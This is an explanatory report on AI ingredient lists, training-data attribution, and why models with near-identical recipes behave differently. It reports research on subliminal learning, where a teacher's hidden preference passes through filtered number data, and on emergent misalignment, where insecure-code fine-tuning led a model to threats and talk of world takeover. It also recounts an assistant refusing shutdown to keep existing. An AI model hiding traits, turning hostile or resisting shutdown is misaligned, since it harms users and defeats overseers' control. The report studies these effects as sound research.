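| Research paper | 13,228 | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 19 | 0.02% |

A field counts toward the score if it has an entry, even if the entry is false and usually even if it is useless. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but Erfan and colleagues checked these for placeholder text and found a meaningful description in only 211 cases. Similarly, in the dataset field, a developer who names one dataset out of ten gets the same credit as one who names all ten, or one who names a dataset they never used. Checking such entries against the finished model is a separate and harder problem.

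The numbers can also be too low. Seven fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 lists. It is hard to believe that no developer described an intended use. Xu and colleagues cite a study of 61,665 model cards in which 16.8% had an ethics section, and although the samples differ, it is very unlikely that no developer here wrote about ethics. More likely, the tool does not recognise the relevant text or has nowhere to put it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

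A list's completeness also depends on the developer's habits. Technical limitations appeared in 49% of the lists for models with both a paper and a named dataset, but in 7% of those for models with neither. This is probably because people who document one thing tend to document others, rather than because naming a dataset causes them to write about limitations. Most of the 269 models with the top score belonged to well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and many were copies compressed to run on smaller machines. A high score may therefore reflect good documentation of the original model as much as care by the person who uploaded the copy.

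Gaps also add up along a supply chain, so fairly good records for individual components can still leave most chains incomplete. Licences are among the better-documented details, with an entry for 73% of models. But Xu and colleagues cite a study that followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% of them included at least one component without a declared licence. If each of the three components independently had a licence 73% of the time, about 61% of chains would have a gap (1 − 0.73³ ≈ 0.61). The close match is partly luck, since datasets and applications have their own rates.

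### One record in detail: OLMo 2 7B

OLMo 2 7B Instruct is a useful test because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes far more than most. It is a language model with about seven billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions. Xu and colleagues compared what the OWASP tool and the model card provide with what a reader can find by following links. The record looks roughly like this:

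| Item | Model card or generated list | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Named on the card | |
| Fine-tuning data | Datasets named on the card | |
| Data for the base model | Not named | Named further back in the lineage |
| Technical paper | Link recorded | |
| Energy to train the base model | Marked as missing | 131 megawatt-hours, in the linked paper |
| Emissions | No entry | About 52 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, in the linked paper |
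| Consent of people whose work is in the data | No evidence | None in the documents the card links to |

The tool found the paper and recorded its address, but did not read it. It then reported the energy figure as missing when the figure was one link away. Someone who used the list to compare developers would conclude that the Allen Institute had kept quiet about energy, which is wrong. (The G7 list has no element for energy or emissions, so a developer could follow it fully and leave both out.)

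The missing training data is a more serious gap, because it also bears on security and copyright. The card lists the fine-tuning datasets but omits the much larger body of text used to train the base model. The model would still count as having a dataset entry. To find the base model's data, a reader has to check the model's predecessor, and perhaps that model's predecessor. Of the six instruction-tuned models in the study that listed any datasets, five listed only those from the later stages of training. The 39% of Hugging Face models with a dataset entry therefore probably include many whose main training data is not listed.

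Following a link can also lead to the wrong number. The OLMo 2 paper gives a second emissions figure of about 154 tonnes, presumably for the model with 13 billion weights in the same release. A program that took that figure for the smaller model would record almost three times the correct total. Strictly, neither figure is for the instruction-tuned model, since the energy was used to train its base model.

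### What more reading recovers

Xu and colleagues searched 77 documents about 26 code-writing models from ten publishers for evidence on twenty aspects of what they call ethical sourcing, including consent, licensing, privacy, pay and emissions. They used a language model to answer five yes-or-no questions about each aspect in each document. The questions were, in order, whether the document mentions the aspect, whether it goes beyond a bare mention, whether it specifies a particular thing, process or organisation, whether an outsider could identify that thing, and whether there is something to check, such as a link or a figure. The score is the number of yes answers before the first no, so it runs from 0 to 5. On a sample of 230 cases, the language model's scores exactly matched human scores about three-quarters of the time, after weighting for how the sample was drawn.

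The mean score was 1.77 with the model cards alone. It rose to 2.58 with the addition of the developer's own documents referenced in the model's metadata, then to 2.71 with further documents linked in the card's text, and to 2.82 with documents by other organisations. The share of cases with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%. OLMo 2 7B was close to the average both before and after these additions.

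Adding documents could not lower the score, because the researchers took the best result from any document. The useful findings are therefore the size of the increase and its source. More than three-quarters of the increase came from links in the metadata, which software can follow automatically. AIBOM tools could therefore recover a good deal of missing information without developers writing anything new.

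Filling in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) from linked documents first requires matching each document to the right model. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's metadata points to a paper about an earlier model. Two Qwen models link to code repositories that their owner has since renamed and that now describe Qwen3. The StarCoder2 paper gives emissions for the versions with three and seven billion weights and leaves the figure for the 15-billion version for later, yet the largest version received full marks for emissions because its card links to the same paper. Correcting the DeepSeek and Qwen errors lowered the average score across the 26 models surveyed only from 2.71 to 2.69, but such errors matter more to a buyer who wants to know about one model. Xu and colleagues recommend that an AIBOM record which model and version each linked document describes, which a web address alone does not show.

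Even the full set of documents leaves large gaps. The average score was 0.54 out of 5 for working conditions and 1.04 for fair wages. A high score means that readers can check a developer's claim, not that the developer behaved well. The StarCoder paper received a 5 on wages for disclosing an hourly rate of $7.30, with an explanation that took account of minimum wages in different countries, but readers still have to judge whether the pay was fair.

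Records can also become less complete over time. The papers for the first two generations of OLMo report emissions figures, but the OLMo 3 paper does not. An auditor who read only the model cards would miss this change, because none of the cards included emissions figures.

### Developers of closed models

Hugging Face is a site for sharing models, so neither study covers companies that sell access to a model without releasing its weights. The best comparison for those companies is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in December 2025. The mean score was 41, down from 58 the year before. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the mean as 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

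The fall in scores does not prove that companies disclosed less, because the researchers also changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and added new companies. But part of the fall probably does reflect less disclosure. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. Under the same new rules, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37, while IBM and Writer raised their scores.

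Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the index's category for basic facts about the model, which includes its size, components, architecture, and the kinds of input and output it handles. Several G7 elements cover the same facts. Companies also scored poorly on training data, as in earlier years. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that disclosed none of the key information about energy, carbon or water. Individual entries in the index may be out of date because the models it assessed have since had successors.

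As a group, the five companies that release their weights scored higher than the eight that do not, overall and in every area. Yet three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half. With released weights, a buyer can compute the hash, count the weights and read the architecture from the files without the developer's help, but can't tell from them what the training data was. With a closed model, the buyer has to rely on the company for the hash, weight count and architecture too. Under the G7 guidance, a list author who cannot get the file should enter the hash as unknown.

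## Can a model's behaviour be traced to particular training data?

If a developer filled in every dataset field on an AI ingredient list and published the data, anyone could check whether a particular web page went into the model, but not whether that page influenced the model's answer "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital. Researchers call the problem of tracing this influence data attribution. They can solve it almost exactly for small training runs. For large ones, the estimates are rough, and testing them is so expensive that nobody knows exactly how rough they are.

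### Leaving one example out

A training example's contribution is usually defined counterfactually, as how much the output would change if the developer had left that example out and trained the model again. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, and a model trained without a certain encyclopedia page gives it 0.90, the page contributed 0.05. Measuring this directly takes one training run per example, so a billion documents would need a billion runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this approach typically infeasible.

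Chance complicates the definition, because training twice on identical data normally gives two different models. If a model's answer changes after someone removes a page from the data and retrains it, part of the change may be due to chance. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) study one specific model, fixing the random starting values and the order of the examples so that only the data differs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how the data affects the range of outputs over many training runs. They find that some examples change that range drastically without necessarily changing the average. An auditor investigating a deployed model needs to know how the data affected that particular model, while a developer choosing data for the next model may care more about the effect over many runs.

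### The influence-function estimate

Statisticians developed the influence function as a shortcut in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. It estimates how the model would change if training gave an example slightly less weight, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the effect of removing the example.

Let *θ* stand for all the weights, *L*(*z*, *θ*) for the loss on a training example *z*, and *n* for the number of examples. In the simplest case, training finds the *θ* with the lowest average loss. Now give one example *z* a little extra importance ε, so that training minimises

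(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) + ε *L*(*z*, *θ*)

At the lowest point every slope is zero. The extra term changes the slopes by ε∇*L*(*z*), where ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss on *z* with respect to each weight. The weights then shift by some amount Δ*θ* until the slopes are zero again. The Hessian *H* is a table showing how fast each slope changes as each weight changes, so a shift of Δ*θ* changes the slopes by *H*Δ*θ*. The two changes have to cancel:

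*H*Δ*θ* + ε∇*L*(*z*) = 0, so Δ*θ* = −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

Let *f* be the output of interest on the test case, such as the loss on "Canberra". For a small shift, *f* changes by roughly its own gradient ∇*f* times Δ*θ*. Each example starts with importance 1/*n*, so removing one means setting ε to −1/*n*, a step that *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, also uses. The minus signs cancel:

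change in *f* ≈ (1/*n*) · ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

From right to left, ∇*L*(*z*) is the push that the example gives the weights, the inverse Hessian *H*⁻¹ turns that push into a movement, and ∇*f* turns the movement into a change in the output. (The raised T means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.)

The mean of a few numbers is about the simplest model one can train. Take 2, 4 and 9, let *θ* be a single weight, and let the loss on a number *x* be ½(*θ* − *x*)². The *θ* with the lowest average loss is the mean, 5. The output of interest is *θ* itself, so ∇*f* is 1. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The Hessian is 1, because the slope *θ* − *x* rises by 1 whenever *θ* does. The estimated effect of removing 9 is therefore

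(1/3) × 1 × 1 × (−4) ≈ −1.33

The mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so removing 9 actually lowers the mean by 2. The estimate is too small because it assumes that every step towards removal has the same effect as the first. As 9 is given less weight, the other two numbers make up more of the average, and each further step has a bigger effect. The error shrinks with more data. For a mean of *n* numbers, the estimate is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, which is 99.9% for a thousand numbers.

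Neural networks break the method's assumptions, although large datasets should therefore suit it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train a network to a lowest point of the loss, and that the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, which leave the formula without a clear definition. The Hessian is also too large to compute, since it would have 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights. Researchers approximate it and adjust it so that it has an inverse, but the adjustment changes what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) accordingly treats a score as the trained model's response to giving an example more importance, and not as a direct prediction of the result of retraining without it.

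### Why contributions do not add up

Even a perfect answer to the leave-one-out question can mislead. Imagine a program that answers a question by finding the training sentence most like it and copying the city named there. Its data contains two copies of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and one sentence saying that the largest city in Australia is Sydney. A user asks for the capital:

| Sentences removed | Answer |
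|---|---|
| None | Canberra |
| First copy | Canberra |
| Second copy | Canberra |
| Both copies | Sydney |

When an answer depends on a document that appears in the training data several times, removing one copy doesn't change the answer. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out contribution of zero, even though together they determine the answer. If an answer depends on combining two different documents, removing either one destroys it, so both get full credit. In general, then, an answer can't be divided into percentage contributions from each training document.

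Data Shapley, one of the methods surveyed in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), averages each example's contribution over many different subsets of the data, so that the credit adds up to the total. Each copy of the Canberra sentence would get half. That seems a fair way to divide a payment, but it needs many training runs, and it doesn't imply that deleting one copy would do half the damage of deleting both. This matters in practice because web text contains many repeated facts.

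### Datamodels, TRAK and the retraining test

Another approach is to retrain a model many times, each time on a different random subset of the training data, and fit a simple formula to the outputs. This formula, called a datamodel, predicts one output from a list of which training examples were present. It takes a starting value and adds a number for each example present. *Datamodels* (2022) tested such formulas on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, using subsets that were not used in the fitting. The predictions matched the average output of 100 retrained models almost perfectly. An additive formula can therefore work well for random subsets even though contributions don't strictly add up, but fitting it takes a great many training runs.

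*TRAK* (2023) uses far fewer trained models, 20 or 100 in some of its tests. It treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, compresses each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, and then applies a formula close to the influence estimate. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the linear step introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, although too much compression can destroy this separation. The proofs cover only models with fewer weights than training examples.

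Researchers usually judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which works as follows:

1. Remove a random part of the training data, often 1%, and retrain. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, retrained 300 models at each of two removal sizes.
2. Record how the output changed in each retrained model.
3. Predict each change by adding up the scores of the removed examples.
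4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the true changes. A score of 1 means that they come in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

This is a demanding test of whether a method predicts anything real, but it compares only the order of predictions, so a method can do well even if its predictions are a thousand times too large. The test is also poor at detecting errors in how a method handles duplicates. If it removes 1% of the data at random, the chance of removing both copies of a document is about 1 in 10,000, so wrongly giving both copies a score of zero would barely lower the method's result on the test.

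### The first large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to trace large language models' behaviour to training data in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights, whereas the previous largest had 300 million. Their method, EK-FAC, builds an approximate Hessian for each layer out of much smaller tables.

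In their best-known example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" but were otherwise unrelated, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The larger model seems to have connected texts by theme, but a person picks out the theme after seeing the results, and a theme is easy to find.

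Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many passages. If that is right, even a perfect method would often trace an answer to many documents that each contributed a little. They acknowledged that influence functions poorly match the results of actually retraining a neural network, and that they could search only a fraction of the training text.

### Accuracy, scale and cost since 2025

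Ilyas and Engstrom showed in 2025 that the poor match comes largely from the approximations. Their method, MAGIC, calculates the influence exactly by working backwards through the training run, from the final output to the first batch, and adding up each example's effect at every step. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights that they had fine-tuned. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the images and did no better than guessing on Gemma. The test slightly disadvantaged those methods because they were designed to predict an average over training runs, and it used one fixed run. MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because it too assumes a straight line, as in the example of 2, 4 and 9.

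To achieve this accuracy, the method needs three to five training runs for every output explained. If a model cost $10 million to train, tracing one answer would cost $30–50 million. The method also needs the original data order and a training procedure in which small changes to the data have small effects, a condition many standard procedures don't meet. An outside auditor could hardly use it without the developer's help, and even a complete G7 record would not contain the data order.

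Later work has looked for compromises that need less computation. Chen and colleagues run MAGIC's backward calculation on combinations of outputs, so 100 calculations cover 500 outputs. Li and colleagues compress the stored gradients of the training examples, which makes repeated searches fast.

| Method | Largest model | Score against retraining, on small models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2025) | 2 billion weights, fine-tuning data | 0.96–0.97 | 3–5 training runs per output |
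| SPELL, by Chen and colleagues (2026) | 92 million weights, fine-tuning data | 0.45–0.55 | 100 backward calculations for 500 outputs |
| EK-FAC (2023) | 52 billion weights, part of the pretraining data | 0.39 | 20 hours for 487 outputs |
| LoRIF, by Li and colleagues (2026) | 70 billion weights, fine-tuning data | 0.34 | 5 minutes for 487 outputs, plus 511 gigabytes of storage |
| TrackStar (2024) | 8 billion weights, all the pretraining data | 0.26 | 4 minutes for 487 outputs, plus 575 gigabytes of storage |

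The scores for MAGIC and SPELL come from different experiments than the rest, so only the last three rows are directly comparable. Li and colleagues measured those three on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights.

The table shows a trade-off between accuracy and scale, and none of the scores comes from a large model trained from scratch. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its training text, the broadest search of the five. But nobody retrains a model that large hundreds of times to check the results. Li and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model for one extra step on the examples that LoRIF ranked highest, then measured how much more likely the original output became. The largest increase was 0.39%, twice what a rival method achieved. This is evidence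 of some effect, but it doesn't show what would have happened without those examples. They also tested individual removals on GPT-2 small with 1,024 training examples, where the correlation with the true effects was about 0.40.

Faster methods may help a developer find documents worth reading, but a high influence score does not prove that a document caused the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when someone changed a language model's training data.

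### Do the scores find the right documents?

Sindlinger and colleagues controlled what small language models could learn from. For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, along with sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. They trained a second model on what was left. If only the model trained with the removed sentences knew a fact, it had presumably learned it from them, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

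At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names. For models trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top ten mentioned only one. Results were better for grammar, at up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself". Some of the apparent misses may be real influences, since a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee".

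Retraining the Wikipedia model without the supporting sentences lowered its accuracy on these facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. In some cases, removal improved the answers. For example, a model trained without Warsaw in its data no longer gave Warsaw instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Deleting a document can therefore change answers about facts that the document doesn't mention.

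Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that repetition makes attribution harder. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact appeared in fifty. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, an ordinary search formula that compares words, did well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the invented facts.

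These failures occur partly because the gradient for a word shrinks as the model becomes confident of it, so the words that state a well-learned fact have little effect on the result. Yu and colleagues changed the loss to remove this effect and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Some of these failures can therefore be fixed, but finding all fifty documents still doesn't show what removing one of them would do.

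### OLMoTrace and matching text

A simpler tool looks for training text that matches the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It is fast because it uses an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it.

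For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training data. It keeps the runs that are long or contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by how well they fit the whole conversation. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the program showed web pages with the same words. A user can open a page and judge whether it is a reliable source.

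Such a match does not show that the training text caused the output. A page that says "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would match the model's answer perfectly, yet the model would almost certainly give the same answer without that page. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes of an output, or even as evidence for the output.

Documents can also influence a model's output without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming variables. Each changed name broke a match, and for longer passages the true source no longer ranked first. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of moral judgements by an OLMo model, 86% of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Decisions are short, so little matching text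 is expected there, but the decision is the part a user most wants to explain.

### What a data inventory can answer

An inventory can show what is in the training data if the data itself is accessible. A person can search for their home address, a publisher for its articles, and a security team for a file it knows to be poisoned. An ingredient list that gives only names and hashes is not enough, since someone must have the text to search it. Publishing the text also carries risks, because a search tool makes private and copyrighted material easier to find.

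A rights claimant may only need to show that its work was in the training data. A publisher that objects to the copying of its articles for training, for example, doesn't have to prove that they affected any particular answer. Paying claimants according to their work's influence is much harder. If two newspapers print the same agency report, the leave-one-out method could assign no credit to either, because removing one copy leaves the other in the data. Sindlinger and colleagues also warn that errors in influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation.

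Searches can also reveal test contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. An exact match with a whole test question is strong evidence of contamination, but a partial match is weaker. For example, OLMoTrace found one step of OLMo's solution to a 2024 mathematics competition problem word for word in the training data, but the step calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which appears in many exercises. The search could also miss a translated or reworded question.

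An inventory of the training data is not enough to work out how the model would behave without a given document, or which documents to remove to correct a fault. People can't reliably work this out by reading the data either, since in some experiments harmless-looking data has changed a model's behaviour. Developers who declare no datasets leave even simpler questions about the data's content unanswered. They could still run searches for outsiders without publishing the data, because only the operator of a tool like OLMoTrace needs the full training data, but the outsiders would have to trust that the developer had searched all of it.

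## Can models with nearly the same ingredients behave differently?

Researchers can test how well an ingredient list predicts behaviour, without tracing any answer to its source, by training two models with almost the same ingredients and comparing what they do. Such models usually have similar abilities and average test scores, but they can differ sharply in particular answers and preferences. In a few experiments, one of the two became hostile.

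For a fair test, assume a conscientious developer has filled in every element of the G7 list for the model and its datasets. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group mentions hyperparameters only as an example of what could go under model properties, so many honest developers would list few of them. Hashes differ even between training runs that behave alike, so a buyer can learn very little about a model's behavior from a different hash.

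### When only the random seed changes

A random seed is a number from which a computer generates its random choices. In training, it usually sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained groups of models that differed only in their seeds. Models in the same group did about equally well on ordinary tests but differently on unfamiliar data, such as eye scans from a type of camera not represented in the training set. They called the problem underspecification, because the data and the training procedure don't determine which of many equally good models training produces.

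For language models, the seed seems to have little effect on average. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of small open models, so that each of five sizes had ten runs with different seeds. Most runs developed similarly, though a few were outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for a model with three billion weights trained with three different seeds. The average scores on a set of standard tests were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Scores on a grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points.

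The seed can matter more when a developer is testing whether a change to the recipe helped. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) examined a warm-up in which a model trains on artificial strings of brackets before it trains on real text. Each set-up ran three times, and in some set-ups the warm-up reduced the amount of real text the model needed in one run but increased it in another.

Models with similar averages can also disagree about particular words. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Its measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible words, where *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities, and is zero only if the models agree exactly. If one model gives "Canberra" 0.95 and "Sydney"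 0.05, and the other gives them 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence is about 0.017. During training the models first became more alike, then drifted apart, and then only the larger ones slowly came together again. Agreement came faster and more reliably for common words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words.

A false record of seeds can also mislead researchers. The PolyPythia project released some models that supposedly differed only in their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that these models had not used different seeds for those weights, so they had to train new ones. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) had earlier suggested that data order might matter somewhat more than starting weights, but it appears to have relied on the mislabelled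 models. If so, those models agreed closely because their starting weights were the same.

Accurate G7 lists for two runs that differ only in seed would have different hashes and perhaps different dates. A reader could safely predict from them that the runs would have similar average scores, but not which run would be an outlier or where the two would disagree.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

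Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a much stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Give a model, the teacher, a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as 192, 437, 362.
3. Throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the system prompt.
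5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student often answers "cat", although no animal appears in its fine-tuning data. A developer who compared this student with one trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher would write nearly the same list for both. The base model and training method would match, and both dataset descriptions would mention synthetic number sequences. The dataset hashes would differ, and the provenance element might too, but only if the developer thought the teacher's system prompt was worth recording. Someone who knew the research might then become suspicious, though almost nobody would have in 2024.

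Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. In a simple version of the argument, the student has weights *θ*₀ and the teacher has slightly different weights, *θ*₀ + Δ. Let *J* be the table of slopes that shows how each of the student's outputs changes with each weight. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs on any text differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student learns by reducing half the squared difference, one training step with learning rate η moves its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether that is towards the teacher, multiply the movement by Δ entry by entry and add up the results:

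Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Training on numbers can therefore make the student more like the teacher in other respects too. If the two models started from different weights, they would have different slopes and the argument would fail.

This is a weak guarantee, since a small movement in the teacher's direction may not be enough to pass on a preference for cats. It also assumes that the teacher has different weights, but in the basic experiment the teacher only has a different prompt.

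### One dataset, two students

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained copies of one seven-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. One copy named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while another did so 3% of the time, close to the rate without this training.

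The difference was in the method of fine-tuning. The student at 3% had full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The student at 87% had low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method that needs fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two thin tables, and their width, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can take. This student's corrections had rank 1. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers and a rank-1 correction only 8,000.

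Feng and colleagues found that several kinds of restriction on how a student could change led to more side effects, though they had started from the idea that a tightly restricted change would have fewer. They suggest that a restricted student can't easily memorise individual sequences, so training produces a simpler change that accounts for all of them, and loving cats happens to be such a change. Using more distinct sequences had a similar effect. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. For high-rank students, forty passes over 10,000 sequences passed on less of the preference than two passes over 25,800 different ones.

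The two students' dataset entries would all match, including the hashes. Only the fine-tuning method would differ, if the developer recorded it, and many readers who noticed the difference would have predicted the opposite result. Specialists disagreed too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is strongest at middle ranks and disappears with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak at middle ranks, then showed that it came from using one learning rate for all ranks. When they tuned the rate for each rank separately, the lowest ranks had the strongest effect. They chose the rates that gave the most transfer, so 87% is a best case.

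A model's answers also depend on the system prompt in use. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves 98% of the time. The rate was 13% with no system prompt and 1% with the default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. Before training, the rate was 9%. All three tests of the trained model used the same weights, so any list of what went into those weights would also be the same.

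Other experiments suggest that the effect is common but erratic, so a developer who knew everything that went into a model would still have to test for it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight fine-tuning tasks it tested, yet in a summarisation task a preference for whales transferred almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models.

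### Does the student need the same ancestor?

Defenders of ingredient lists can reasonably reply that if a trait passes through unrelated data only when teacher and student share a base model, buyers can use a record of lineage to identify the risk. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this premise. It found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

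Tang and colleagues tested the idea more finely, using Pythia models with 160 million weights that shared some parts of their history and not others. They compared each student with control students that had trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control did:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
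|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared ancestry makes the effect much stronger, but some transfer happens without it. The last column leaves out every student that failed to beat the controls, so the typical gain between unrelated models is smaller than it shows. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. In a set of OLMo models with about a billion weights, the median gain was 9.6 points when teacher and student had the same base model and between 2 and 4 points otherwise. In these models, shared starting weights gave no clear advantage over shared training text.

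The lineage argument is weaker for distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just from the text. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with this method. But the training signal included the teacher's probabilities for animal names, and removing them greatly reduced the effect, so much of the preference was not hidden.

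A related experiment, phantom transfer, also works between model families. A teacher model that likes, for example, the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to the country. Later work, which Feng and colleagues review, found that subtle hints often remained in the text and that people could identify many of them. Someone who read the data carefully might have detected this transfer, but knowing only the dataset's name would not have revealed it.

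The evidence gives a good reason to record lineage for datasets as much as for models. A buyer has to know both the student's base model and the model that generated its training data. The G7 list has a place for the base model, but its entry for synthetic data does not specifically mention the model that generated the data. If the same ancestor were listed for both, a buyer would at least know what to test for.

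### Insecure code and unrelated conduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported another side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The model then gave hostile answers, including some about harming people and taking over the world, to questions unrelated to code. The rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6%, which is the better guide, on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

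*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two control experiments in which the models did not become broadly misaligned. One model was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the second model still wrote insecure code about as often as the original model. A small share of its answers were also misaligned when its system prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class.

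An ingredient list would probably distinguish secure from insecure code, if the developer knew the difference and described the data honestly. A reader could then predict that the model would write insecure code, but probably not that it would make threats. The teaching version is a harder case, because "program code with security flaws" would accurately describe both datasets. The user's stated reason for wanting the code changed the model's behavior, and few people would think to record that reason.

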